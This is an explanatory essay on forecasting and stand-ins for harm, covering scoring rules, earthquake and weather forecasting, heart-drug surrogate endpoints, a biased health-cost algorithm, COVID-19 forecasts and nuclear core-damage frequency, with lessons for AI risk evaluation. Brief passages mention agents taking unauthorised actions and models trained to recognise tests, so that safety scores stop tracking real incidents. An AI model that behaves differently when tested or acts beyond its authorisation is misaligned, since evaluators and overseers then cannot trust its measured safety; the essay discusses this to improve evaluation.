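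Accuracy treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as $k$, Finley's errors add up to $72+23k$ and those of the constant forecast to $51k$. His forecasts are better whenever $k$ is above about 2.6, which seems likely for tornadoes. Chan's proposal to grade developers on the accuracy of their predictions has the same problem when nearly all the answers are "yes".

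### Why squared error favours blurred maps

Many AI weather models learn by minimising squared error, which penalises a sharp forecast twice if it puts a storm in slightly the wrong place. If 10 mm of rain is equally likely to fall in either of two neighbouring squares, a forecast that puts it all in one square has a 50% chance of being wrong about both.

| Forecast for the two squares | Expected total squared error |
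| --- | --- |
| 10 mm in one, none in the other | 100 |
| None in either | 100 |
| 5 mm in each | 50 |

A forecast of light rain in both squares gets the best score, even though that outcome is certain not to happen. Masi and Balestriero note that this kind of scoring favors models that blur their forecasts and drop small, intense events. Bröcker and colleagues cite work showing that AI weather models can have good error scores while producing maps that are too smooth and physically unrealistic.

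The blurred forecast correctly gives the average rainfall in each square, which is 5 mm. The probability of heavy rain would be more useful to someone planning for floods.

### Scores that reward honesty

Forecasters often have to publish a single number without being told whether it should be an average, a median or something else. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how serious this problem can be, using a simulated asset whose value is usually small but sometimes jumps. A statistician who knows how the simulation works forecasts the true average each day. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Each forecaster is scored, and lower scores are better.

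| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Each forecaster does best on one score, although only the statistician knows anything about the quantity being forecast. On average, squared error is smallest for a forecaster who reports the mean, and absolute error is smallest for one who reports the median. In this simulation, the median is less than half the mean.

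AI incidents could easily have the same lopsided pattern. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of causing no serious incidents next year and a 10% chance of causing 100. The mean is 10 and the median is zero. The expected absolute error is 18 for a forecast of 10 and 10 for a forecast of zero. A regulator who asked for the expected number of incidents but scored the answers by absolute error would therefore reward developers for forecasting zero.

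A scoring rule is *consistent* for a quantity if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true belief about it. In Gneiting's notation, if $t$ is the true value of the quantity under the forecaster's beliefs about the outcome $Y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S(t,Y)]\le\mathbb{E}[S(x,Y)]$$

for every other forecast $x$, where $S$ is the penalty. If $t$ is the only forecast with the lowest expected penalty, the rule is *strictly consistent*. A quantity that has such a rule is *elicitable*.

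Means are elicitable, and so are probabilities, because a probability is the mean of an outcome coded as 0 or 1. Quantiles are also elicitable. To score a forecast of the value that an outcome will exceed only 5% of the time, the rule gives a penalty of 0.95 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.05 for each unit it is too high. Raising the forecast reduces the expected penalty until the chance of exceeding it falls to 5%. The same method can score the quantiles that Jones and colleagues extrapolate, which estimate the risk score that one prompt in $n$ will exceed.

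*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the variance, the mode and *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, among the quantities that are not elicitable in general. The reason is easiest to see for the variance:

- Suppose a strictly consistent rule exists, and two different beliefs about the outcome give the same value $t$.
- Reporting $t$ then gives the best expected score under both beliefs, so it also does under a coin flip between them. The coin flip must therefore have the value $t$ as well.
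- But an outcome that is certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does one that is certain to be 10. A coin flip between them has a variance of 25, so no such rule can exist.

This matters for catastrophic risk because it is natural to ask for "average damage in the worst 5% of years", but no score applied to that number alone can reliably reward honest answers. Forecasters can instead publish a full probability distribution, which *proper scoring rules* can assess.

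### Judging only the disasters

Even a good scoring rule can favor the worse forecaster if people apply it only after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated a forecaster with the best available information and an alarmist who added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the informed forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the alarmist's was 2.51. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the alarmist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

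This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if nobody checks forecasts until a disaster happens, a forecaster who exaggerates a warning faces no penalty in the meantime and gets great credit afterwards.

Forecasters can also face serious consequences for failing to warn. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

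Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what they predicted rather than by what happened. For AI, this means checking all the forecasts that gave a model a 10% chance of causing a serious incident, including those for models that caused none. Suppose one evaluator gives each of 100 models a 1% chance, another gives each a 50% chance, and one model causes an incident. The second evaluator has the lower squared error on that model alone (0.25 against 0.98), but the first has the lower average over all 100 models (0.01 against 0.25).

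### Parkfield and the move to rates

Seismologists once hoped to predict individual earthquakes. Near Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had occurred in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of about 22 years apart. In 1985, the US Geological Survey endorsed a prediction that the next would come around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come before 1993. Scientists covered the area with instruments. The earthquake came in September 2004, with the expected magnitude and in roughly the expected place, but more than a decade after the deadline. The instruments recorded no clear warning signs.

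The prediction's range was too narrow for so few earthquakes. The gaps between them varied from 12 to 32 years, and a standard 95% interval based on all five gaps would have run from about 1966 to 2010. That range includes 2004 but is too wide to be very useful. The seismologists got a narrower range by treating the 1934 earthquake as an exception that came early.

The review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *prediction*, which names the time, place and size of a particular earthquake, from a *forecast*, which gives the probability of earthquakes within a stated area, period and range of magnitudes. Most claimed predictions have failed. Seismologists have largely moved to forecasts because these can be tested against many earthquakes instead of one.

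The main testing programme, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), began in 2007. It grew out of a five-year experiment in California that started in 2006. Modellers divided the state and its surroundings into small cells, and each cell into narrow ranges of magnitude. For every combination, they submitted the number of earthquakes they expected. If a forecast expects $\lambda$ earthquakes and $n$ occur, its score for that cell is

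$$n\ln\lambda-\lambda-\ln(n!).$$

If the true expected number is $q$, the average score is highest when $\lambda=q$, so forecasters do best by reporting the number they actually expect. Apart from the sign and a term that no forecast affects, this is the rule Williams and colleagues used for ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) develops the general theory of scoring forecasts of events scattered in this way.

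CSEP runs the models at its own testing centres, so modellers can't adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome. Zhang and colleagues call such testing against future earthquakes the gold standard, because someone who tests a model on past data may have unknowingly fitted it to that data.

Seismologists have also learned to insist on simple baselines. *Nature* published a study in which a neural network with 13,000 parameters appeared to forecast the locations of aftershocks. Two other researchers then matched its performance with a two-parameter model. But Zhang and colleagues found that only 66.9% of papers using AI to forecast earthquakes compared their results with any baseline.

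### Why hazard maps show shaking

A rate of earthquakes doesn't tell an engineer how strong to make a building. A moderate earthquake nearby can shake it as hard as a large one far away, and soft soil can amplify both. Since the late 1960s, engineers have therefore combined earthquake rates with estimates of how shaking weakens with distance. For a given site, the yearly rate of shaking stronger than some level $a$ is

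$$\lambda(a)=\sum_i \nu_i\,P(\text{shaking}>a\mid i),$$

where $\nu_i$ is the yearly rate of earthquakes of type $i$, defined by size and location. The sum resembles the weighted sum over contexts in AI evaluation, with earthquake rates in place of shares of use.

Suppose a nearby fault produces a moderate earthquake once every 50 years, and each one has a 5% chance of shaking the site harder than $a$. A distant fault produces a huge earthquake once every 400 years, and each one has a 40% chance of doing so. Each fault then causes shaking above $a$ at a rate of 0.001 a year. Their combined rate of 0.002 a year gives about a 10% chance of such shaking in 50 years. Many hazard maps show the level of shaking that has this chance of being exceeded. That level is an elicitable quantile.

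Shaking also has an advantage over deaths as a target, because it doesn't change when people respond to the forecast. If a city strengthens its buildings after seeing the map, fewer people will die but the ground will shake just as hard, so seismologists can still check the forecast. The closest equivalent for AI misuse might be the number of serious attempts, including those a filter blocks, although a filter also discourages some people from trying.

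At any one site, shaking at the 10% level occurs about once in 475 years, so seismologists have to compare many sites at once to check a map. These comparisons provide less evidence than the number of sites suggests, because one large earthquake can shake hundreds of them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The 1950 forecast is a good precedent for predicting whatever can be predicted, but Charney and colleagues could use known physics to relate the height of the 500-millibar surface to winds and storms. No comparable theory relates a benchmark score to the number of people harmed.

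Weather forecasters also check their work every day against the same atmosphere. Model output statistics let them learn how a quantity they could predict was related to rain, even where the physics was too complicated to calculate. AI evaluators could in principle fit similar equations linking test scores to incidents, but companies replace their models within months, and an equation fitted to one model may not hold for the next. The ChatGPT misbehaviour rates are the closest AI equivalent to a daily weather check, because evaluators can test a forecast against hundreds of thousands of replies within weeks.

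Weather services have a milder version of the replacement problem, since each new computer model makes different errors. Before using a new model, they can run it on years of past weather and refit their equations. This works because the model doesn't affect the weather. OpenAI's deployment simulation reuses old conversations in much the same way, but only for one reply, because what users write next depends on the chatbot's reply.

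Forecasting rare AI catastrophes is more like forecasting earthquakes than forecasting weather. The five-year California experiment recorded only 31 earthquakes large enough to count, although the faults hardly changed in that time. Few AI models stay in use for five years, so a similar experiment on AI would have to pool incidents from many models and companies.

Seismologists can also estimate how often large earthquakes happen by counting small ones. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, so 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in a given period suggest about one of magnitude 6 or more. Nobody has established such a ratio for AI incidents. If one exists, counting minor unauthorised actions by agents would help forecast serious ones. But a developer that trains its models to avoid minor unauthorised actions could change the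 ratio without making serious ones rarer.

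## How medicine, epidemiology and nuclear safety chose stand-ins for harm

Doctors, epidemiologists and nuclear regulators rely on stand-ins for harm because waiting for the harm itself would take too long or let too many people die. Seismologists similarly count small earthquakes to estimate large ones. Medical researchers have tested their stand-ins most directly, in trials that also recorded deaths, and several stand-ins failed to predict those deaths.

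### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

A *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that researchers use in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report that these irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of death from heart complications. Suppressing them therefore seemed an obvious way to save lives.

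Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed irregular heart rhythms well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them only for patients whose irregular rhythms were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had yet shown whether they reduced deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would reduce deaths among heart-attack survivors. It recruited survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (75%) qualified and were assigned to a drug or a placebo. Every randomised patient had therefore already done well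 on the surrogate, which gave the drugs an excellent chance of showing a benefit.

The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on those drugs were dying. The table shows the final totals by cause after an average of ten months, as reported in Journal Watch, a digest of medical research.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
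| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the rate of the deaths that doctors had hoped to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and heart attacks that patients survived were about as common with the drugs as without them, so a trial that counted only these nonfatal events would also have missed the danger. Moricizine later turned out to raise the risk of death as well.

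Even when a trial counts deaths, its result may not apply to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result to people with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Why correlation is not enough

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Irregular heartbeats did predict death, but it was a mistake to infer that a drug that removed them would also remove the risk.

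Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had just worked out what that inference requires. He defines a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "the treatments do not differ" is also a valid test of the same claim about the true outcome. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S(t)$ the history of the surrogate up to time $t$, and $\lambda_T$ the rate at which patients reach the true outcome, such as death. The two main criteria are

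$$\lambda_T(t\mid S(t),Z)=\lambda_T(t\mid S(t)),\qquad \lambda_T(t\mid S(t))\neq\lambda_T(t).$$

The first condition requires that knowing which treatment a patient had adds nothing to the forecast once a doctor knows how the surrogate has behaved in that patient. The second requires the surrogate to predict the outcome to some degree. Prentice also excludes treatments whose various effects on the surrogate exactly cancel out when risk is averaged.

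Correlation satisfies only the second criterion. In an invented example, half of untreated patients have extra heartbeats. Of these patients, 4% die within a year, compared with 1% of untreated patients without extra beats. A drug cuts the share of patients with extra beats to 10%.

| | Share with extra beats | Deaths among them | Deaths among the rest | Deaths overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
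| No drug | 50% | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Drug, as the surrogate predicts | 10% | 4% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Drug that is also toxic | 10% | 8% | 5% | 5.3% |

In the last row, patients with extra beats still die at a higher rate, and the drug still removes most of the extra beats, yet deaths more than double. The first criterion fails because patients without extra beats die at a rate of 1% untreated and 5% on the drug. Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*.

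Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can mislead:

- It accompanies the disease but isn't on the path that leads to harm.
- The disease does harm by several paths, and the treatment changes only the one that the surrogate measures.
- The treatment works by a path that the surrogate doesn't register.
- The treatment has effects of its own that are unrelated to the disease.

They consider the last of these the most important. Their examples from heart medicine show how far apart the two measurements can be.

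| Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinidine, for irregular rhythm | Normal rhythm after a year in 50% of patients instead of 25% | Rose from 0.8% to 2.9% |
| Milrinone, for heart failure | Heart pumped more blood, and patients could exercise more | Rose from 23% to 29% |
| Various treatments in 50 cholesterol trials | Cholesterol fell by 10% on average | Rose by 1% |
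| Simvastatin, for high cholesterol | Cholesterol fell by 25% | Fell by 30% |

In the 50 cholesterol trials, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as hoped, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%. Fleming and DeMets chose these cases to make a point, so the table can't be used to estimate how often surrogates fail. It does show that the same surrogate failed for one group of treatments and worked for another.

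Prentice expected this, since his definition applies to a particular set of treatments and not to a disease in general. How much people smoke could be a good surrogate for comparing two educational campaigns against lung cancer, but it would be useless for testing a pill that protects smokers' lungs, because the pill could work without anyone smoking less.

The criteria are hard to apply. Checking the first one requires data on the true outcome, which researchers wanted to avoid collecting, and failing to find a leftover effect of treatment doesn't prove that none exists. A surrogate that meets the criteria can show whether a treatment has an effect, but could still misstate the size of that effect. The 2024 checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols* therefore treats the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

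Newer methods pool many trials. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) explains that statisticians measure whether patients with a better surrogate reading do better, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. A forecast for a new drug depends on the second relationship, which also gives the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a benefit. Suppose that in past trials each 10% fall in a marker went with a 4% fall in deaths, give or take 6 percentage points. A new drug would have to lower the marker by more than 15% before statisticians could rule out the possibility of no benefit.

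### What drug regulators accept now

Under American law, a surrogate that is known to predict a benefit to patients can support ordinary approval of a drug. One that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit can support *accelerated approval*, which gives people with serious conditions faster access to the drug but requires the manufacturer to keep studying it afterwards.

The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* shows that the agency usually accepts a surrogate only for narrow uses. Each entry names a disease, a group of patients, a measurement and, in most cases, how the drug works. For example, reduced amyloid plaque in the brain can support accelerated approval of a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, but only if the drug is a monoclonal antibody. Bone density is acceptable for testing an osteoporosis drug in men once the drug has prevented fractures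 in postmenopausal women. Blood pressure is one of the few surrogates listed for drugs of any mechanism. The FDA decides case by case even for listed surrogates and updates the table every six months. It leaves out surrogates that supported an accelerated approval if later trials failed to show the expected benefit.

Confidence in a surrogate can also grow. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets listed the amount of HIV in a patient's blood as a doubtful surrogate, partly because new drugs seemed to lower it only briefly. The FDA now grants ordinary approval to HIV treatments based on whether they reduce the virus to undetectable levels.

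The FDA still prefers to measure the real outcome. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes draft guidance from June under which a clinical endpoint "is preferred when feasible". A company that uses a surrogate must justify the link between the drug's effect on the surrogate and its effect on patients. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on what the health service should pay for, wants the link and its uncertainty quantified.

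### Health spending as a measure of health need

Software can accurately predict the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The program gave each patient a risk score, and a hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% for enrolment. The hospital wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

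Obermeyer and colleagues compared about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. Among patients scoring at the enrolment threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, about 26% more than the 3.8 for White patients. The program predicted spending about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, because of unequal access to care and other barriers. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap in illness between patients with equal scores would raise the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

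They then trained new models on the same records and changed only the *label*, the quantity that a model learns to predict.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% |
| --- | --- |
| Total spending | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted spending cut this difference by 84%, to 7,758. But a condition gets into the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. People who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are, whether health is measured by diagnosed conditions or by spending, so the remaining bias may be larger than 16% of the original.

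A more accurate spending forecast would not have fixed this, because it would have reproduced the difference in spending more closely.

### Cases, admissions and deaths

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collaboration between university researchers and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams, eventually covering reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Cases come before admissions and deaths, so a reliable forecast of cases would have given hospitals the most warning.

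Cases are also the hardest to predict because they come first. Suppose 10,000 people test positive this week, and 1% of people who test positive die about three weeks later. A forecaster can expect roughly 100 deaths in three weeks among people who are already infected. But the number of new cases that week will depend on infections that haven't happened yet. It will be about 22,000 if cases grow by 30% a week and about 5,100 if they shrink by 20% a week.

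*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) examined about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Most teams did better than a baseline that assumed no change. But the forecasts were worst when cases were rising fast, which is when hospitals most needed a warning. During those rises in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the actual counts fell inside the forecasts' 95% intervals.

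Forecasts of deaths did better. Cramer and colleagues (2022) found that about two-thirds of 27 models beat a similar baseline, and that a combination of the teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. But errors in forecasts 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as in forecasts one week ahead.

Case counts were also a flawed stand-in for infections because they depended on testing. If infections rise by half while the share that gets reported drops from 40% to 20%, reported cases fall by 25%. Home tests, whose results mostly went unreported, made the problem much worse. Admission counts depend less on who chooses to take a test, and hospitals need them to plan beds and staff.

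The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts because too many actual counts fell outside the predicted ranges. When it relaunched the hub in late 2024, it asked teams to forecast hospital admissions. Cases give the earliest signal, but forecasters could predict admissions better, and hospitals could use those forecasts directly.

### From deaths to damaged reactor cores

Serious nuclear accidents are decades apart, so regulators can't learn from outcomes week by week. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set two health goals for power plants. For people living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At the death rates the NRC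 used, these goals correspond to annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

Checking a plant against those limits means modelling the weather, the evacuation and each person's radiation dose. The NRC therefore adopted as stand-ins the frequencies of two events that come earlier in an accident. *Core damage frequency* is how often engineers expect the reactor's fuel to overheat and be seriously damaged, and its benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. *Large early release frequency* is how often they expect a large amount of radioactive material to escape before people nearby can leave, and its benchmark is 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year.

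A short calculation in an NRC study from 2007, known as NUREG-1860, connects the benchmarks to the health goals:

$$\underbrace{10^{-5}}_{\text{early release}}\times\underbrace{0.03}_{\text{prompt death}}=3\times10^{-7}<5\times10^{-7},$$

$$\underbrace{10^{-4}}_{\text{core damage}}\times\underbrace{0.004}_{\text{fatal cancer}}=4\times10^{-7}<2\times10^{-6}.$$

The 0.03 and 0.004 are the chances that an accident of each kind kills a given person nearby. They are the highest values in a detailed study of the Surry plant in Virginia. The cancer figure also assumes that the containment building, which is meant to keep radioactive material in, is open. A plant that meets the benchmarks should therefore meet the health goals with some margin. These upper bounds are based on physics, which is a much firmer basis than the correlation used to justify the heart drugs.

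The argument covers only the harms in the original goals. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. Radiation killed nobody promptly, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and the Japanese authorities attribute over 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath. Neither stand-in measures such deaths or abandoned land. Both also apply to one reactor at a time, so they don't account for a single tsunami disabling several. They also leave out the pools where plants store used fuel.

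Core damage frequency is also calculated rather than counted. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that every safety system fails. The result is too low if they overlook a shared cause of failure. Two backup generators that each fail 2% of the time will fail together only 0.04% of the time if their failures are independent, but more often if a flood can disable both.

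Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors, five cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the American benchmark. Five meltdowns are too few to show whether American plants meet the benchmark, and three of them came from one flood and another happened in a Soviet design that no American plant uses. The NRC gets more information from near misses. It reviews equipment failures at working plants, calculates how likely each was to end in core damage, and tracks any with at least a one-in-a-million chance as a precursor.

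### The conditions AI evaluation meets

These stand-ins differed in how well people understood the path to harm, how often they could check it, and how much the system changed in the meantime.

| Stand-in | Path to the harm | Checks against the harm | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra heartbeats | Plausible but incomplete | None until after wide use | High |
| Health spending | Depended on access to care as well as illness | Possible from existing records, but late | Fairly high |
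| COVID-19 cases | Well understood | Weekly | Low, as behaviour and testing changed |
| Core damage frequency | Mostly known physics | A handful of accidents | High, since plants change slowly |

A stand-in for harm can still be useful when either its causal basis or its checks against real outcomes are weak. Core damage frequency has almost no such checks and relies on physics. The case forecasts concerned an unstable system, but weekly counts soon revealed their failure. The stand-in used for the heart drugs had neither a complete causal account nor a check against outcomes, and hundreds of thousands of people took the drugs.

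In AI, the misbehaviour rates that OpenAI forecasts for ChatGPT come closest to meeting all three conditions. The simulated event is nearly the same as the real one, so the forecast needs hardly any assumptions about cause and effect, and the company can soon count how often the real event happens. Scores on hacking puzzles meet none of the conditions, since experts dispute how they relate to real attacks and nobody has checked the resulting forecasts against later losses. The laboratory trial with novices was the right kind of check on computer-based biology tests, but it was too small to be decisive.

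Stability is the hardest condition for AI to meet. If a training method is the treatment, a safety score is the surrogate and incidents are the outcome, Prentice's definition requires that the method affect incidents only through what the score measures. Training that teaches a model to recognise tests breaks this requirement, much as a drug does when the surrogate misses its toxicity. A score that was a valid surrogate for last year's training method may therefore not be valid for this year's, even if safer models have always scored higher.

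In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw more hopeful lessons from the history of drugs, cars and aircraft. They want measures that track real-world performance and are repeatedly refined, and institutions to do the work. Their best example of a check after release is the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, which helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and changed dosing advice for boys aged 12 to 17. For AI, they suggest comparing benchmark results with monitoring of real use. If monitoring showed that people often misunderstand working code that a model wrote, testers could start to measure how readable the code is.

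AI evaluations fell far short of this standard. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system.

They also explain why the comparison with other industries is imperfect. Developers design generative AI for open-ended use, the same input can produce different outputs, and people may form relationships with a chatbot that change over months. The varying outputs seem the least serious of these problems, because patients also respond differently to the same drug, and trials handle that by enrolling enough of them. Open-ended use is a much stronger objection, because the FDA accepts a surrogate for one disease in one group of patients, and a general chatbot has no comparably defined uses. Evaluators could still accept a benchmark for a particular product, such as a medical assistant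 for nurses, and withdraw the benchmark when later incidents contradict it.

AI developers can study more people than drug companies can. A developer could randomly assign some users to a new model and others to the old one, then compare the harms, as CAST did with deaths. Detecting a rise in a harm from 1 to 2 in 100,000 users with 80% power would take about 2.4 million users in each group, and a large chat service has that many. The developer would also need to learn of the harm, but chat logs rarely show an injury or fraud that follows a conversation.
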